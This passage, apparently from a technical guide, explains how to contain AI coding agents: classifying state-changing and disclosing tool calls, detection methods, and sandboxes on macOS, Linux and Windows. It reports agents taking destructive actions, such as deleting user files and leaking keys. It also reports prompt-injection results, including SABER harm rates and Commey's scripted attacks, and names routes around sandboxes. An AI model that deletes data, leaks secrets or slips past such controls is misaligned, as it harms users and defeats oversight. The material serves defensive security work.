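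Vasilakis and colleagues use a short script that downloads five years of US temperature readings from a public weather archive, pipes them through a series of small text tools and prints the highest value for each year. The script has no output file, but the archive's servers probably log every download, and `sort` may write temporary files. A strict definition of changing state would therefore put the script in the same category as a database reset. Someone who had to approve every call in that category would soon approve them all out of habit.

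Caches, logs and lock files should not be exempt as a class, because their contents can matter. With the option `--lf`, pytest uses its cache to run only the tests that failed last time, which is 2 of 50 in its documentation's example. With another, non-default setting, a run with no recorded failures skips every test and exits successfully, so a wrong or altered cache could make a broken project appear to pass. The documentation recommends clearing the cache on each run on build servers, where correctness is more important than speed.

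A better approach is to exempt state based on where it is stored and which programs read it. Let W(x) be the part of the state that the defender has decided to protect. A call counts as state-changing if W(T(c, e, x)) ≠ W(x). W can leave out a temporary folder that the harness empties at the end of the session, if no program outside the sandbox reads it. It should include a cache that the developer's own tools will later rely on. Defining W makes the exemptions an explicit design decision that a colleague can check. Because teams may define W differently, the same call can count as state-changing for one team but not for another.

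### Change and disclosure

Some of the most damaging calls change no protected state. `cat .env` only reads a file, but if a later call sends the key in that file to a stranger, the harm may be greater than that of any deletion. Comparing the machine before and after would still show no difference. On this view, a defence should not be built around state-changing calls.

Counting the stranger's server as part of the state, since it now holds a key it did not hold before, would make the definition consistent but not very useful. Every search engine query would become a state change, and the defender cannot inspect the stranger's server anyway. This definition would also locate the harm in a trivial new log line, when the damage comes from who can now read the key.

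Disclosure therefore needs its own definition. A call discloses information when it makes that information available to someone who should not have it. The reading and the sending can happen in separate calls. An agent might read a configuration file early in a session for a good reason, then an hour later fetch a web page whose address includes a key from that file. Each call looks routine on its own. A reviewer can often assess a change from a single call and its circumstances, but to assess a disclosure, the reviewer must know what the agent has already read.

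A read-only command can still disclose data. Its output goes into the prompt, so if the model runs on a provider's servers, a copy leaves the machine. Many teams accept this for source code but might not for customer records. An egress allowlist that applies only to the agent's commands does not prevent this disclosure, because the harness sends the prompt.

Changes and disclosures also have different remedies. Restoring a backup can reverse a change, but after a leak the best available step is to make the information useless, which is possible for a password but not for a medical history. A defender can prevent changes by limiting writes and the rights attached to credentials, and disclosures by limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data.

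A containment design needs separate lists for calls that change state and calls that disclose data. Hu and colleagues' benchmark looks for both leaks of sensitive data and destructive file changes, and grouping them works for a benchmark that records the whole run inside its own sandbox. A defender planning controls has more reason to separate them, because a team with a single list could block all writes to disk and easily overlook that data can still leak over the network. Some calls belong on both lists. For example, `git push` to a public repository changes a remote record and publishes the files, and `chmod -R 777` changes permissions and exposes the folder to every other account on the machine.

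## How to find every state-changing call

No single method finds every call that changes state. A defender can look up each command's name, parse the full command line, rely on labels from the tool's author, analyse the tool's code, or run the call in a disposable copy of the environment and record what changed.

A method for finding calls that can change protected state may miss some of them, and those calls then run without anyone noticing what they do. It may also raise false alarms by flagging calls that cannot change protected state, which can keep the agent from finishing its work or take up a reviewer's time. Flagging every call that at least one of two methods flags may reduce misses and never adds any, but it includes the false alarms of both methods.

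### Names and arguments

The easiest method is a list of forbidden names. The harness compares the first word of each command with entries such as `rm` and `chmod` and blocks any match. No list can name every dangerous program, because the agent can write a new script and run it. A list of permitted names is safer by default because an unfamiliar program causes a false alarm instead of a miss. It still misses some state-changing calls, since most people would permit `find` and `sort` despite their destructive options.

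Codex's `untrusted` approval policy checks more than a command's name. According to OpenAI, Codex still requires approval for destructive Git operations and for Git commands whose options redirect output or override settings.

Checking options requires a parser that splits the line wherever the shell would start a new command, identifies each program with its options and redirections, and looks up a rule for that combination, much as PaSh does with its annotations. Someone has to write the rules for each program and revise them when a new version behaves differently, as npm 12 did.

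Parsers typically fail by wrongly predicting what the shell or the program will do with the text. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe a one-line script that a language model wrote to empty the script's own folder. The script computed the folder's name at run time. When the script was started from some locations, that step failed and left the name blank, so `rm` began deleting everything the user could write to. The paths that `rm` targeted do not appear in the script's text. A checker that rejected every path computed at run time would catch this script, but it would also reject a lot of ordinary shell code.

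### Labels from the tool's author

MCP servers offer their tools to a harness through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes four optional labels that a server can attach to a tool:

| Label | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
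| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True |

A harness reads the labels when it connects, with almost no overhead, and can, for example, skip the confirmation for a read-only tool. The defaults treat an unlabelled tool as state-changing, so a missing label should cause at most a false alarm, although harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. If `readOnlyHint` wrongly marks a tool as read-only, the harness misses that tool's state-changing calls, and nothing in the protocol prevents this mislabelling.

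When the protocol's designers reviewed the proposal, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. The specification lets each client decide how much weight to give the labels, but requires it to treat labels from untrusted servers as untrusted. A client can still safely act on a warning from any server, because a false warning only causes an unnecessary prompt, but it can rely on a label that says a tool is safe only if it trusts the server. OpenAI's Codex partly follows this logic by requiring approval for any tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only.

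A developer can mislabel a tool without any bad intent, for instance by changing the code and forgetting to update the description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers disclose side effects and that marketplaces reject tools that omit consequential ones. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that even an accurate label protects a user only if it leads the harness to prompt them. The server can send the user its own question only if the harness supports such questions. Otherwise the server must proceed or refuse without the user's answer, and the specification does not settle which.

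The labels are also coarse. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry. They found the labels in wide use, but the labels cannot fully express whether an effect is reversible or whether the service can confirm afterwards that it occurred. Each label also applies to a whole tool, so a tool that accepts any database query has to be labelled for the most harmful query it could run. Labels work best for tools with a single narrow job, unlike a shell.

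### Analysing a tool's code

If a tool's source code is available, another program can search it for possible effects without running it. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, built a prototype for MCP servers written in Rust. Their analyser starts at the function that handles a tool call and follows the flow of data through all the code that function can reach. It records an effect wherever it finds a library function that writes a file or opens a connection. It then outputs a synopsis, a short summary that links the tool's inputs to its effects.

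The synopsis of one file-writing tool showed that the text to be written could reach the network as well as the disk. To imitate a real data leak, Adam and colleagues had added a function that reported usage statistics and left it out of the tool's description, so a defender who relied on the description would have missed it.

The same tool shows why this kind of analysis rejects harmless calls. The agent supplies the file path only when it makes the call, so an analysis that covers every possible run has to allow for every possible path. Under a policy that permits writes only in the workspace, the harness must refuse the tool entirely, even when the agent wants to write to `workspace/test/tests.py`. A more lenient analyser would again miss some state-changing calls. No analyser can be exact for every program, a classic result in computability theory, so its designer has to choose between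 missing some of these calls and rejecting some harmless ones.

Adam and colleagues' remedy is for the developer to put a small sandbox around each file write or network request inside the tool, which checks the actual path or address during the call. A further pass of the analysis confirms that no effect bypasses these sandboxes and that the tool's code cannot change their settings. For a remote tool, the harness would also need proof that the server is running the code the analyser examined.

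They compared four arrangements by replaying saved agent sessions in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis plus small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

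Six hand-built cases illustrate the idea but do not measure how often it works. The comparison also favours the combined approach. Adam and colleagues assumed it would have a correct policy for each prompt, while the fixed sandbox used one policy throughout and left the network open. Closing the network would have stopped both leaks that the sandbox let through, but it would also have blocked a legitimate push to GitHub.

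The larger problem for a coding agent is that the analysis covers only code in the tool's own language. It cannot follow a shell command, a database query or a web request, so it has to assume each could do anything. The synopsis of a tool that runs arbitrary commands would therefore be accurate but useless. Many tool servers are also written in Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably than Rust and would produce more false alarms.

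### Running the call in a disposable copy

Observing a call requires no prior knowledge of the program. Lamprou and colleagues' Linux tool, `try`, observes a command using an overlay, a file system made of layers. The real files form the lower layer, which the command can read but not alter. Anything the command writes goes into an upper layer, and a deletion leaves a marker there that hides the file below. Together, the layers appear to the command and its child processes as the ordinary file system. When they finish, `try` lists every file they added, modified or deleted, and the user can apply all, some or none of the changes. Applying the recorded changes is safer than approving the command and running it again, because a second run might behave differently.

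Observing what a command does can reveal effects that the other methods miss. For example, `try` recorded effects that the preview mode of rsync, a file-copying program, can leave out of its log. Lamprou and colleagues also used `try` to derive descriptions of standard Unix commands, and in three cases they found effects that PaSh's handwritten descriptions had omitted.

In most of Lamprou and colleagues' tests, commands under `try` took between 1.0 and 8.3 times as long as usual. `try` was 4.9 to 82.6 times slower than programs' built-in previews, but it still took only 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 for the previews. Reading the results may take longer than producing them. Lamprou and colleagues acknowledge that the number of effects can overwhelm a user, and they offer an add-on that asks a language model to summarise them, which makes the review depend on a model's judgement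 again.

Observation typically misses calls because it covers only the path that ran. A script might delete files only on a certain date, or only when it finds production settings, and a trial without that condition won't reveal the deletion. Repeating the trial from several starting states helps, but a defender can't test every state. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` for mistakes and accidents, and exclude programs that deliberately attempt to evade it.

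Remote changes are harder to observe. The project's page, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns that `try` is not a full sandbox and lets all network calls through. The version in Lamprou and colleagues' paper can turn the network off, but `npm install` may then fail before its effects can be observed. With the network on, any remote change is real, and the caller may not learn whether it happened. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, so the agent repeats the call and pays the invoice twice.

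SABER, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, replaces outside services with simulated ones and starts each run in a fresh container. Its rules count a run as harmful if a recorded change to the environment, which Hu and colleagues call a state delta, breaks a general safety rule, or if a command or other tool call matches a harmful pattern listed for that task. A language model then reads the record and can add a violation, but it cannot remove one that the rules found:

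H(r) = H_rule(r) ∨ H_llm(r)

H(r) is true if run r was harmful, and ∨ means "or". The pattern lists work better in SABER than they would in an ordinary project, because Hu and colleagues built the hazards and knew what to look for. The simulated services show what an agent tried to send, but not what a real service would have done with it.

In SABER, 70.1 per cent of runs on tasks with planted instructions were harmful, not counting runs in which the model failed to act or refused unnecessarily. In 23.0 per cent of the runs counted, the harm came from several steps together, so a check that examines one call at a time could miss about a third of the harmful runs. On tasks with no attacker, 68.3 per cent of runs were still harmful. Even allowing for SABER's concentration on hazards, a detector that looks only for signs of an attack would miss a good part of the harm.

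### What a boundary does not have to predict

All five methods rely on prediction. Even observation assumes that the next run will resemble the trial. An enforced boundary doesn't, because the kernel checks the actual path when a process asks to open a file for writing, and it allows or refuses the request regardless of the command's name or phrasing. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) found that the command checkers of all eight coding agents passed some commands that their policy forbade, while a read-only sandbox tested on its own allowed no file changes in two suites (0 of 55 and 0 of 28).

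A boundary restricts actions by location, so it may let an agent delete a good source file in the workspace but stop it from updating a harmless cache elsewhere. If a destination is permitted, the boundary usually cannot distinguish a request that reads a record from one that deletes it. The defender therefore still needs the list of state-changing calls to decide where the boundary should run, which credentials to withhold and which calls need approval. The list also helps the defender find calls that never reach the boundary.

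### Complete mediation and the routes around the shell

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They also advised caution about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authorization may have changed since.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to an untrusted user, its tools to system calls and the program that runs the tools to a kernel. They studied four general-purpose assistants similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users extend with third-party skills. In all four, the code that limited file access had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The kernel comparison also applies to coding agents, with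 one difference. On an ordinary operating system, every program's file access goes through the kernel, but an agent's tool calls may run in several separate processes, and a sandbox around one does not restrict the others.

An operating-system sandbox covers shell commands best, because it extends to every child process. Built-in file tools may bypass that sandbox. If the harness carries out an edit in its own process, which normally has all the user's rights, it must check the path itself. It has to resolve symbolic links first because, as Anthropic warns, a link in a permitted folder can point somewhere else.

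Local tool servers are ordinary programs on the user's machine. In Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic moved them out of the agent's virtual machine, where they were difficult to audit and tended to break after updates. Some also needed access to local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs. The operator of a remote server can change what a tool does after the user has approved it, so the earlier check may no longer apply. In Codex, turning off network access for commands does not turn off web search, which by default uses a cache that OpenAI maintains. The search query itself can disclose information.

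Like Git, a harness can have hooks that run without any tool call from the model. A project's settings file can define these hooks, and the harness may load that file at startup. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by postponing the processing until after the user agrees. A defender should count project settings as a separate route to state changes, since the risk begins when someone opens the folder.

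A sub-agent is another model loop that the main agent starts to do part of a job. Its calls need the same limits as the main agent's. Anthropic cautions against trusting a sub-agent's report more than raw tool output, because the sub-agent may have read planted instructions.

### A procedure, applied to a bug fix

The methods are most useful in combination, with the cheap ones first:

1. List the routes. For each one, write down which process carries out the call, under which account and with which credentials.
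2. Collect real calls from recorded sessions. Codex can export the approval decision and result for each tool call, although this logging is off by default.
3. Treat every call as state-changing until there is evidence that it isn't. Argument rules can clear familiar commands, and labels from trusted servers can clear narrow tools.
4. Run the remaining calls in a disposable copy, from several starting states and with simulated services. Record changed files, processes left running and attempted connections.
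5. For remote calls, check the service's documentation and the credential's scope to find the worst request that the service would accept, and whether anyone could undo it.
6. Try each call at every step of the ladder, with harmless stand-ins for the destructive ones, and note where it first fails. Codex has a `codex sandbox` command for testing programs this way.

The work needs repeating whenever the team adds a tool server, changes a credential or updates the harness.

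The table below applies the procedure to an agent fixing a bug in a JavaScript project. It assumes the four-step ladder from earlier, with `.git` read-only from workspace-write downwards. The allowlist contains only the package registry, and npm keeps its cache in a listed temporary folder. The agent opens pull requests through a remote tool server and queries a shared test database through a local one. Both servers run outside the shell's sandbox. The entries are inferred from these assumptions, not tested on a particular product. In the last column, "allowlist" and "offline" mean the two workspace-write steps.

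| Call | Route | Local effect | Remote effect | Can someone undo it? | First step that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check status: `git status` | Shell | May refresh Git's index | None | Nothing to undo | None |
| Search: `grep -rn parseDate src` | Shell | None | None | Nothing to undo | None |
| Edit `src/date.js` | Built-in file tool | Changes source code | None | Yes, from a recent commit | Read-only, if the harness applies it to this tool |
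| Install: `npm install` | Shell | Adds packages; may run their code | Registry logs the download | Mostly, but not whatever the packages' code did | Offline |
| Test: `npm test` | Shell, then project scripts | Caches, plus anything the tests do | None, unless the tests call a service | Usually | Read-only, if the tests write files |
| Commit: `git commit` | Shell, then Git hooks | Adds to the project's history | None, unless a hook makes a connection | Yes, apart from what hooks did | Allowlist, because `.git` is read-only |
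| Push: `git push` | Shell, then Git hooks | Updates Git's record of the remote branch | Publishes commits; may start a build | Partly; others may have copied them | Allowlist, because the code host is not listed |
| Open a pull request | Remote tool server | None | Creates a record and notifies people | Partly; closing it does not recall the notifications | None |
| Query the database | Local tool server | None | Usually none, but some queries change data | Depends on the query and the backups | None |
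| Deploy: `npm run deploy` | Shell, then project scripts | Build files | Replaces the running version | Partly; an older version may not restore changed data | Allowlist, because the cloud provider is not listed |

Four calls pass every step. That is a problem for two of them, the pull request and the database query, which no setting of the shell's sandbox affects because neither goes through the shell. If the agent opened the same pull request with a command-line program, the allowlist step would stop it. The defender has to limit these calls at the service, with a token that can't open pull requests or a database account that can only read. Anthropic notes that a team can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production. A read-only query still belongs on the list of disclosures.

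The commit and the push fail at the same step, the commit because the `.git` folder is read-only and the push because the code host is not on the allowlist. Adding the host would let the agent publish any commits that already exist. Anthropic regards allowlisting a host as granting access to every function that host offers.

A table that lists calls one at a time also misses what calls do in combination, as when `npm install` brings in code that `npm test` then runs. In a session with Claude 4.5 Haiku, Adam and colleagues saw one call copy a configuration file containing an API key into a project and a later call publish the project to GitHub. After filling in the table, a defender should check it again for pairs in which one call supplies what another runs or sends.

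## Limiting writes to the project folder

In the bug-fix example, workspace-write allowed the edit and the tests but blocked the commit, the push and the deployment. Codex defaults to the offline version of this step. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined the team in September 2025. Windows users could either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or turn on full access and approve nothing.

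### Codex's rules and the reasons for them

OpenAI wants defaults that are conservative but still let the agent do meaningful work. Each rule deals with one problem and usually leaves another open:

| Rule | OpenAI's reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Commands may read nearly everything the user can | Compilers and build tools need files outside the project | Keys stored elsewhere on the disk stay readable |
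| Commands may write in the workspace | Codex can edit source code without asking each time | The agent can ruin any unprotected file there |
| `.git` is read-only | The agent cannot plant Git hooks | Ordinary commits fail inside the sandbox |
| `.codex` is read-only | The agent cannot edit Codex's configuration | A person has to make legitimate changes |
| The network is off | Commands cannot upload what they read | Package managers cannot download anything |

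According to OpenAI, a third folder, `.agents`, has the same protection as `.codex`, and the protection covers everything inside these folders. In some checkouts, `.git` is a file that points to a repository stored elsewhere. Codex then makes the repository folder read-only too, because protecting only the pointer could leave the project's history open to changes.

NVIDIA's red team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, recommends similar controls without referring to Codex. It considers three mandatory: block connections to arbitrary sites, block writes outside the workspace, and block writes to configuration files wherever they are. Codex's default meets the first two but only partly meets the third, because it leaves `package.json`, editor settings and test configuration writable, and these also determine what later programs run. Locking all of them would be awkward because coding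 agents routinely add dependencies and fix broken test set-ups.

NVIDIA recommends six more controls:

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, under a separate user where possible.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization.
- Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation, without carrying an earlier approval over.
- Supply secrets to requests from outside, so that the agent never holds them.
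- Clear out the sandbox periodically, so that code and secrets do not pile up in it.

Codex's default does the opposite of the first, for the reason given in the table. Sandboxing the editor would limit deferred effects, such as those of the altered copy of Prettier, that Codex's own sandbox cannot limit.

Many agents offer much less. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent harnesses and records the simplest and most elaborate version of each component. Codex has the most elaborate safety component, with policy rules, a reviewing model and an operating-system sandbox on all three desktop platforms. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, has the simplest and limits only the agent's spending and number of steps. Its developers still report scores on a standard coding benchmark in the same range as much larger systems,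 so a good score is not evidence that an agent comes with a sandbox. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code after users grew careless about approvals, and has published the sandbox's code. Its policy is much the same as Codex's, with broad reads, writes in the workspace and no network access by default.

### Enforcement on macOS and Windows

On macOS, Codex starts each command through `sandbox-exec`, a program that applies a profile for Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. A much simplified profile for a project in `/Users/ana/app` would look like this:

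```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process*)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/app"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/app/.git"))
```

The second line forbids everything that no later line allows, including network connections. In *Names Are Not Objects*, a study of confinement for coding agents, Commey (2026) explains that when two rules conflict, Seatbelt follows the last one that matches. The line about `.git` therefore has to come after the line that allows access to the project. Commey adds that Apple has deprecated the `sandbox-exec` interface, although agent sandboxes on macOS still depend on it.

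Windows has no ready-made equivalent that suits a coding agent. Wiesen considered three options. AppContainer, the native sandbox, is for applications whose needs are known in advance, and a shell's are not. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a separate desktop, but Codex has to work on the user's own files and tools. Home editions of Windows also don't include Windows Sandbox. Using integrity levels would have meant labelling the project as low-trust, which would have let every other low-trust process on the machine write to it too.

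Codex instead uses a write-restricted token. A token is the record that tells Windows whose rights a process has, and this kind adds a second check to every write. For a file f, let U(f) be true if the account running the command may write to f, and let R(f) be true if at least one identity on a separate list may do so. The write succeeds only if

U(f) ∧ R(f)

where ∧ means "and". Codex creates an artificial identity called `sandbox-write`, puts it on the list, grants it write access to the workspace and denies it access to the protected folders. A document elsewhere on the disk passes the first check, because it belongs to the user, and normally fails the second. The list also includes Windows' "Everyone" group, so any folder that the whole machine may write to stays writable.

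Blocking network access was harder. Wiesen's first version set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, but a program that opened its own connection could ignore them. Windows Firewall can enforce a block, but it cannot single out processes by this kind of token. Codex therefore now runs commands under one of two local accounts that it creates, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. This requires a set-up step with administrator rights. The set-up also has to grant the new accounts read access to the user's files, folder by folder, because they start without it.

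### One launch on Linux

Codex's Linux sandbox combines several kernel features. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of some resource, such as the list of mounted folders or the network connections. Korchagin, in *Sandboxing in Linux with zero lines of code*, calls namespaces the basic building blocks of containers. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces for a single command. Seccomp filters system calls. In Korchagin's example, an image converter can give up its networking calls because it only needs to read and write files. Seccomp can block networking in general, but it cannot limit writes to the workspace because it cannot follow a file's path.

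Suppose that Ana's agent wants to run the tests of the project in `/home/ana/app`. The following command is a simplified version of such a launch:

```
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /tmp /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.git /home/ana/app/.git \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --chdir /home/ana/app \
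      npm test
```

1. **New namespaces.** Bubblewrap first needs a user namespace, inside which it has enough rights to set up the others. Outside it, the process still has only Ana's ordinary rights. The new network namespace has no connection to the outside, and the process namespace hides Ana's other programs.
2. **The no-new-privileges flag.** Bubblewrap sets a flag that stops `execve` from raising a process's rights, so `sudo` can no longer make a command an administrator. No process can clear the flag again. An ordinary process also needs it before the kernel will accept a seccomp filter, which Codex adds as a further block on networking.
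3. **File rules.** Bubblewrap makes the whole file system read-only, then opens `/tmp` and the project for writing, then makes `.git` read-only again. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a set of notes on Codex's source code, gives the same order and calls it critical, because each rule overrides the one before it. If a protected folder such as `.codex` does not exist yet, Codex's launcher can cover the missing name with the empty device `/dev/null`, so that the agent cannot create the folder.
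4. **Change of directory.** The process moves to `/home/ana/app`, where `npm` expects to find the project.
5. **The command.** Bubblewrap gives up the rights it used for the set-up and loads `npm`.

A command that now tries to save a note in Ana's home folder gets an error:

```
$ echo test > /home/ana/notes.txt
bash: /home/ana/notes.txt: Read-only file system
```

The write fails because the folder is read-only in this namespace. Ana owns the folder, so the kernel's usual user ID check would have allowed the write. The same command works in a second terminal that Ana opened herself.

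The result is the same if `npm` starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and a Python test attempts the write:

```
OSError: [Errno 30] Read-only file system: '/home/ana/notes.txt'
```

`fork` puts each child in its parent's namespaces, and `execve` does not move it out of them.

Linux also has Landlock, which restricts access to files without changing what a process sees. *Landlock-ing Linux* (2025) explains that a program lists the kinds of access to limit, names the folders where they should still be allowed, and asks the kernel to apply these rules to the program and its future child processes. This doesn't require administrator privileges. The program can later add more layers of rules, up to 16, but a new layer can only remove permissions, so a process can't regain access it has given up.

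Commey points out that Landlock grants access to whole folder trees and cannot exclude a file inside a tree it has opened. This makes it hard to keep a project writable except for `.git` using Landlock alone, whereas bubblewrap can mount one folder over another. Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback.

Most agents apply one set of limits to a whole session, although a formatter and a test run need different permissions. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that Nono, an open-source sandbox built on Landlock and Seatbelt, can give each tool call its own file and network access, which expires when the call ends. Setting limits for each call still requires someone to work out what access each tool needs.

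### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A process sandbox keeps the command on the user's own machine, next to the user's own programs. Other boundaries move it further away:

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Start-up cost | What security software on the host can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, programs and most files | Milliseconds | Each command |
| Container | Kernel and any mounted folders | A short delay, once the image is on the disk | Usually each process |
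| Container with gVisor | Mounted folders, and the kernel only indirectly | Slightly more than a plain container | Mainly gVisor's own processes |
| MicroVM | Hardware and mounted folders | Hundreds of milliseconds | One virtual machine process |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware and mounted folders | A full boot | One virtual machine process |

A container combines namespaces with its own set of files, so a command inside it finds the programs that someone put in the image and none of the user's. The kernel, however, is the host's. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* advises against relying on that arrangement, because recent kernel flaws have let ordinary users become administrators. The same concern applies to process sandboxes. (On a Mac, a Linux container normally runs inside a virtual machine anyway, because it needs a Linux kernel.)

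gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the contained command and the host. It answers most system calls itself and passes only a limited set on, which leaves less of the host's kernel exposed. A virtual machine gives the command a complete kernel of its own, on simulated hardware. A microVM does the same with fewer features and a faster start. Fedora Magazine's set-up runs ordinary container images as microVMs through a different runtime for the container program Podman, so a team used to containers has little to relearn. One surprise is that the microVM ignores the user specified in the image and starts as the administrator, which the start-up script has to correct.

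A virtual machine clearly provides stronger kernel isolation than a process sandbox. OpenAI still chose a process sandbox for Codex because many developers customize their laptops freely, and reproducing that setup in a container takes work. Some tools run only on the host, and if the container lacks the right compiler, the agent will spend its time fixing the container. This reasoning applies to an agent on a developer's own machine. For companies that build applications on top of agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated computers such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data.

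Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection software, which watches a computer for suspicious activity, could not monitor activity inside the agent's virtual machine. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked the software. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these do not replace live monitoring. A company that has to monitor every process on its laptops may therefore prefer a process sandbox, even though that kind of sandbox relies more on the host's kernel for security.

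### Three products and where the agent runs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its main products, mostly because they have different users. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files are kept only for that session. The code can do almost no harm to the user, but it can't work on the user's project. Claude Code runs commands on the user's machine in a Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox and can ask to go beyond it. Anthropic considers this workable because Claude Code's users are mainly developers who can read a shell command. Claude Cowork is for office workers, who shouldn't have to read shell commands, so Anthropic runs the commands in a virtual machine and mounts only the selected folder and Claude's settings folder.

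Cowork folders have three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third is a useful step between the other two because it would stop an agent from deleting the contracts in a folder while still letting it draft new ones. It probably protects less than its name suggests, since an agent that can overwrite a file can erase its contents. Administrators can also restrict which folders users may mount.

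In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with its commands, so no outside program could let a command run outside it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command is sandboxed, and a planted instruction or a tired user's click can cause it to run a command unsandboxed. However, if Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, including the part that could have helped the user find the problem, so Anthropic moved the loop out and left the commands inside. Anthropic judges the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the agent's code can access.

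Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, makes the same choice for a different reason. His company, Prime Radiant, released prototypes that leave the agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) on the user's Mac and send its commands to a separate Linux machine. That machine can access only the folders the user mounts, each read-only or writable. Willison wanted to keep the agent from modifying itself and its surroundings, which it can do when it runs inside its own sandbox. He also considers a boundary outside the agent easier to audit.

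The split works only if every action the model can take crosses it. Willison's instructions for Pi include an option that turns off the agent's built-in tools, which would otherwise read and write files directly on the Mac. Because the commands run on Linux, compiled packages that the agent installs in a shared project folder may not run on the Mac.

### Full access on a disposable machine

An agent with unrestricted execution on Ana's laptop can reach her documents, keys, other projects and the company network. On a fresh virtual machine with one project, no credentials and no network connection, an agent with the same setting can destroy only the project and the machine.

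Codex's Linux sandbox may not start inside Docker, because Docker can block the system calls that create namespaces. In that case, OpenAI suggests configuring the container to provide the isolation and running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`. Codex then no longer keeps `.git` or `.codex` read-only. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

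How disposable the machine is depends on what it connects to. Deleting it undoes every change on its own disk, but not changes to a mounted folder, which is the user's real folder, or to a remote service. As Help Net Security points out, an agent in a container still has every key passed to it. PocketOS's deletion would still have gone through if the token had been in a virtual machine with unrestricted network access.

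*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) outlines a set-up for a personal computer. A shell script starts a virtual machine for the agent, and a proxy lets the agent contact only a small list of trusted domains. A second proxy checks the traffic between the agent and the model for prompt injections. The script is about 100 lines long, so a single developer could manage the set-up.

### Working on a clone

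An agent running on a disposable machine can damage files outside it mainly through a mounted folder. The alternative is to give the agent a copy of the repository. A script clones the repository into the machine, the agent edits and commits there, and a person reads the commits and merges the ones worth keeping.

Cloning the project is safer than copying its folder. A clone leaves out the original's hooks and any untracked files, such as a `.env` file with keys in it. Commits also bring back only tracked files, so if the agent altered the copy of Prettier in an ignored `node_modules` folder, that change would never reach Ana's editor. The agent can commit normally because it has its own `.git` folder.

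The person merging should fetch only the commits, because copying the agent's whole folder back would also bring along its hooks, Git settings and installed packages. The clone lacks the original's `.env` file, so tests that need it will fail unless someone supplies test credentials. If anyone ever committed a key by mistake, the clone's history probably still contains it.

This design mainly changes when Ana reviews the agent's work. She judges a finished set of changes instead of each command, and she can read the changes in any order and test them in another disposable machine first. A large diff can tire a reviewer as much as a long series of prompts, and a harmful line in a test configuration file is just as easy to miss. But no change takes effect on her laptop until she merges it.

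### What still gets through

Under workspace-write, an agent working directly in the user's project can still read files elsewhere, make changes that take effect later, and damage the workspace itself. Committed work survives because `.git` is read-only, but uncommitted edits and files that Git ignores, such as a local database, may be lost.

Commey tried to measure how much a determined attacker could do with such openings. He assumed that a prompt injection had already succeeded completely, ran 74 scripted attacks on a Mac and checked after each one whether it had reached its goal. With no protection, all of them did. The other results, published in October 2026, were:

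| Protection | Blocked | Held for a person to review | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools and commands | 8 | 0 | 66 |
| The same allowlist with a command sandbox | 18 | 0 | 56 |
| Commey's own system | 58 | 14 | 2 |

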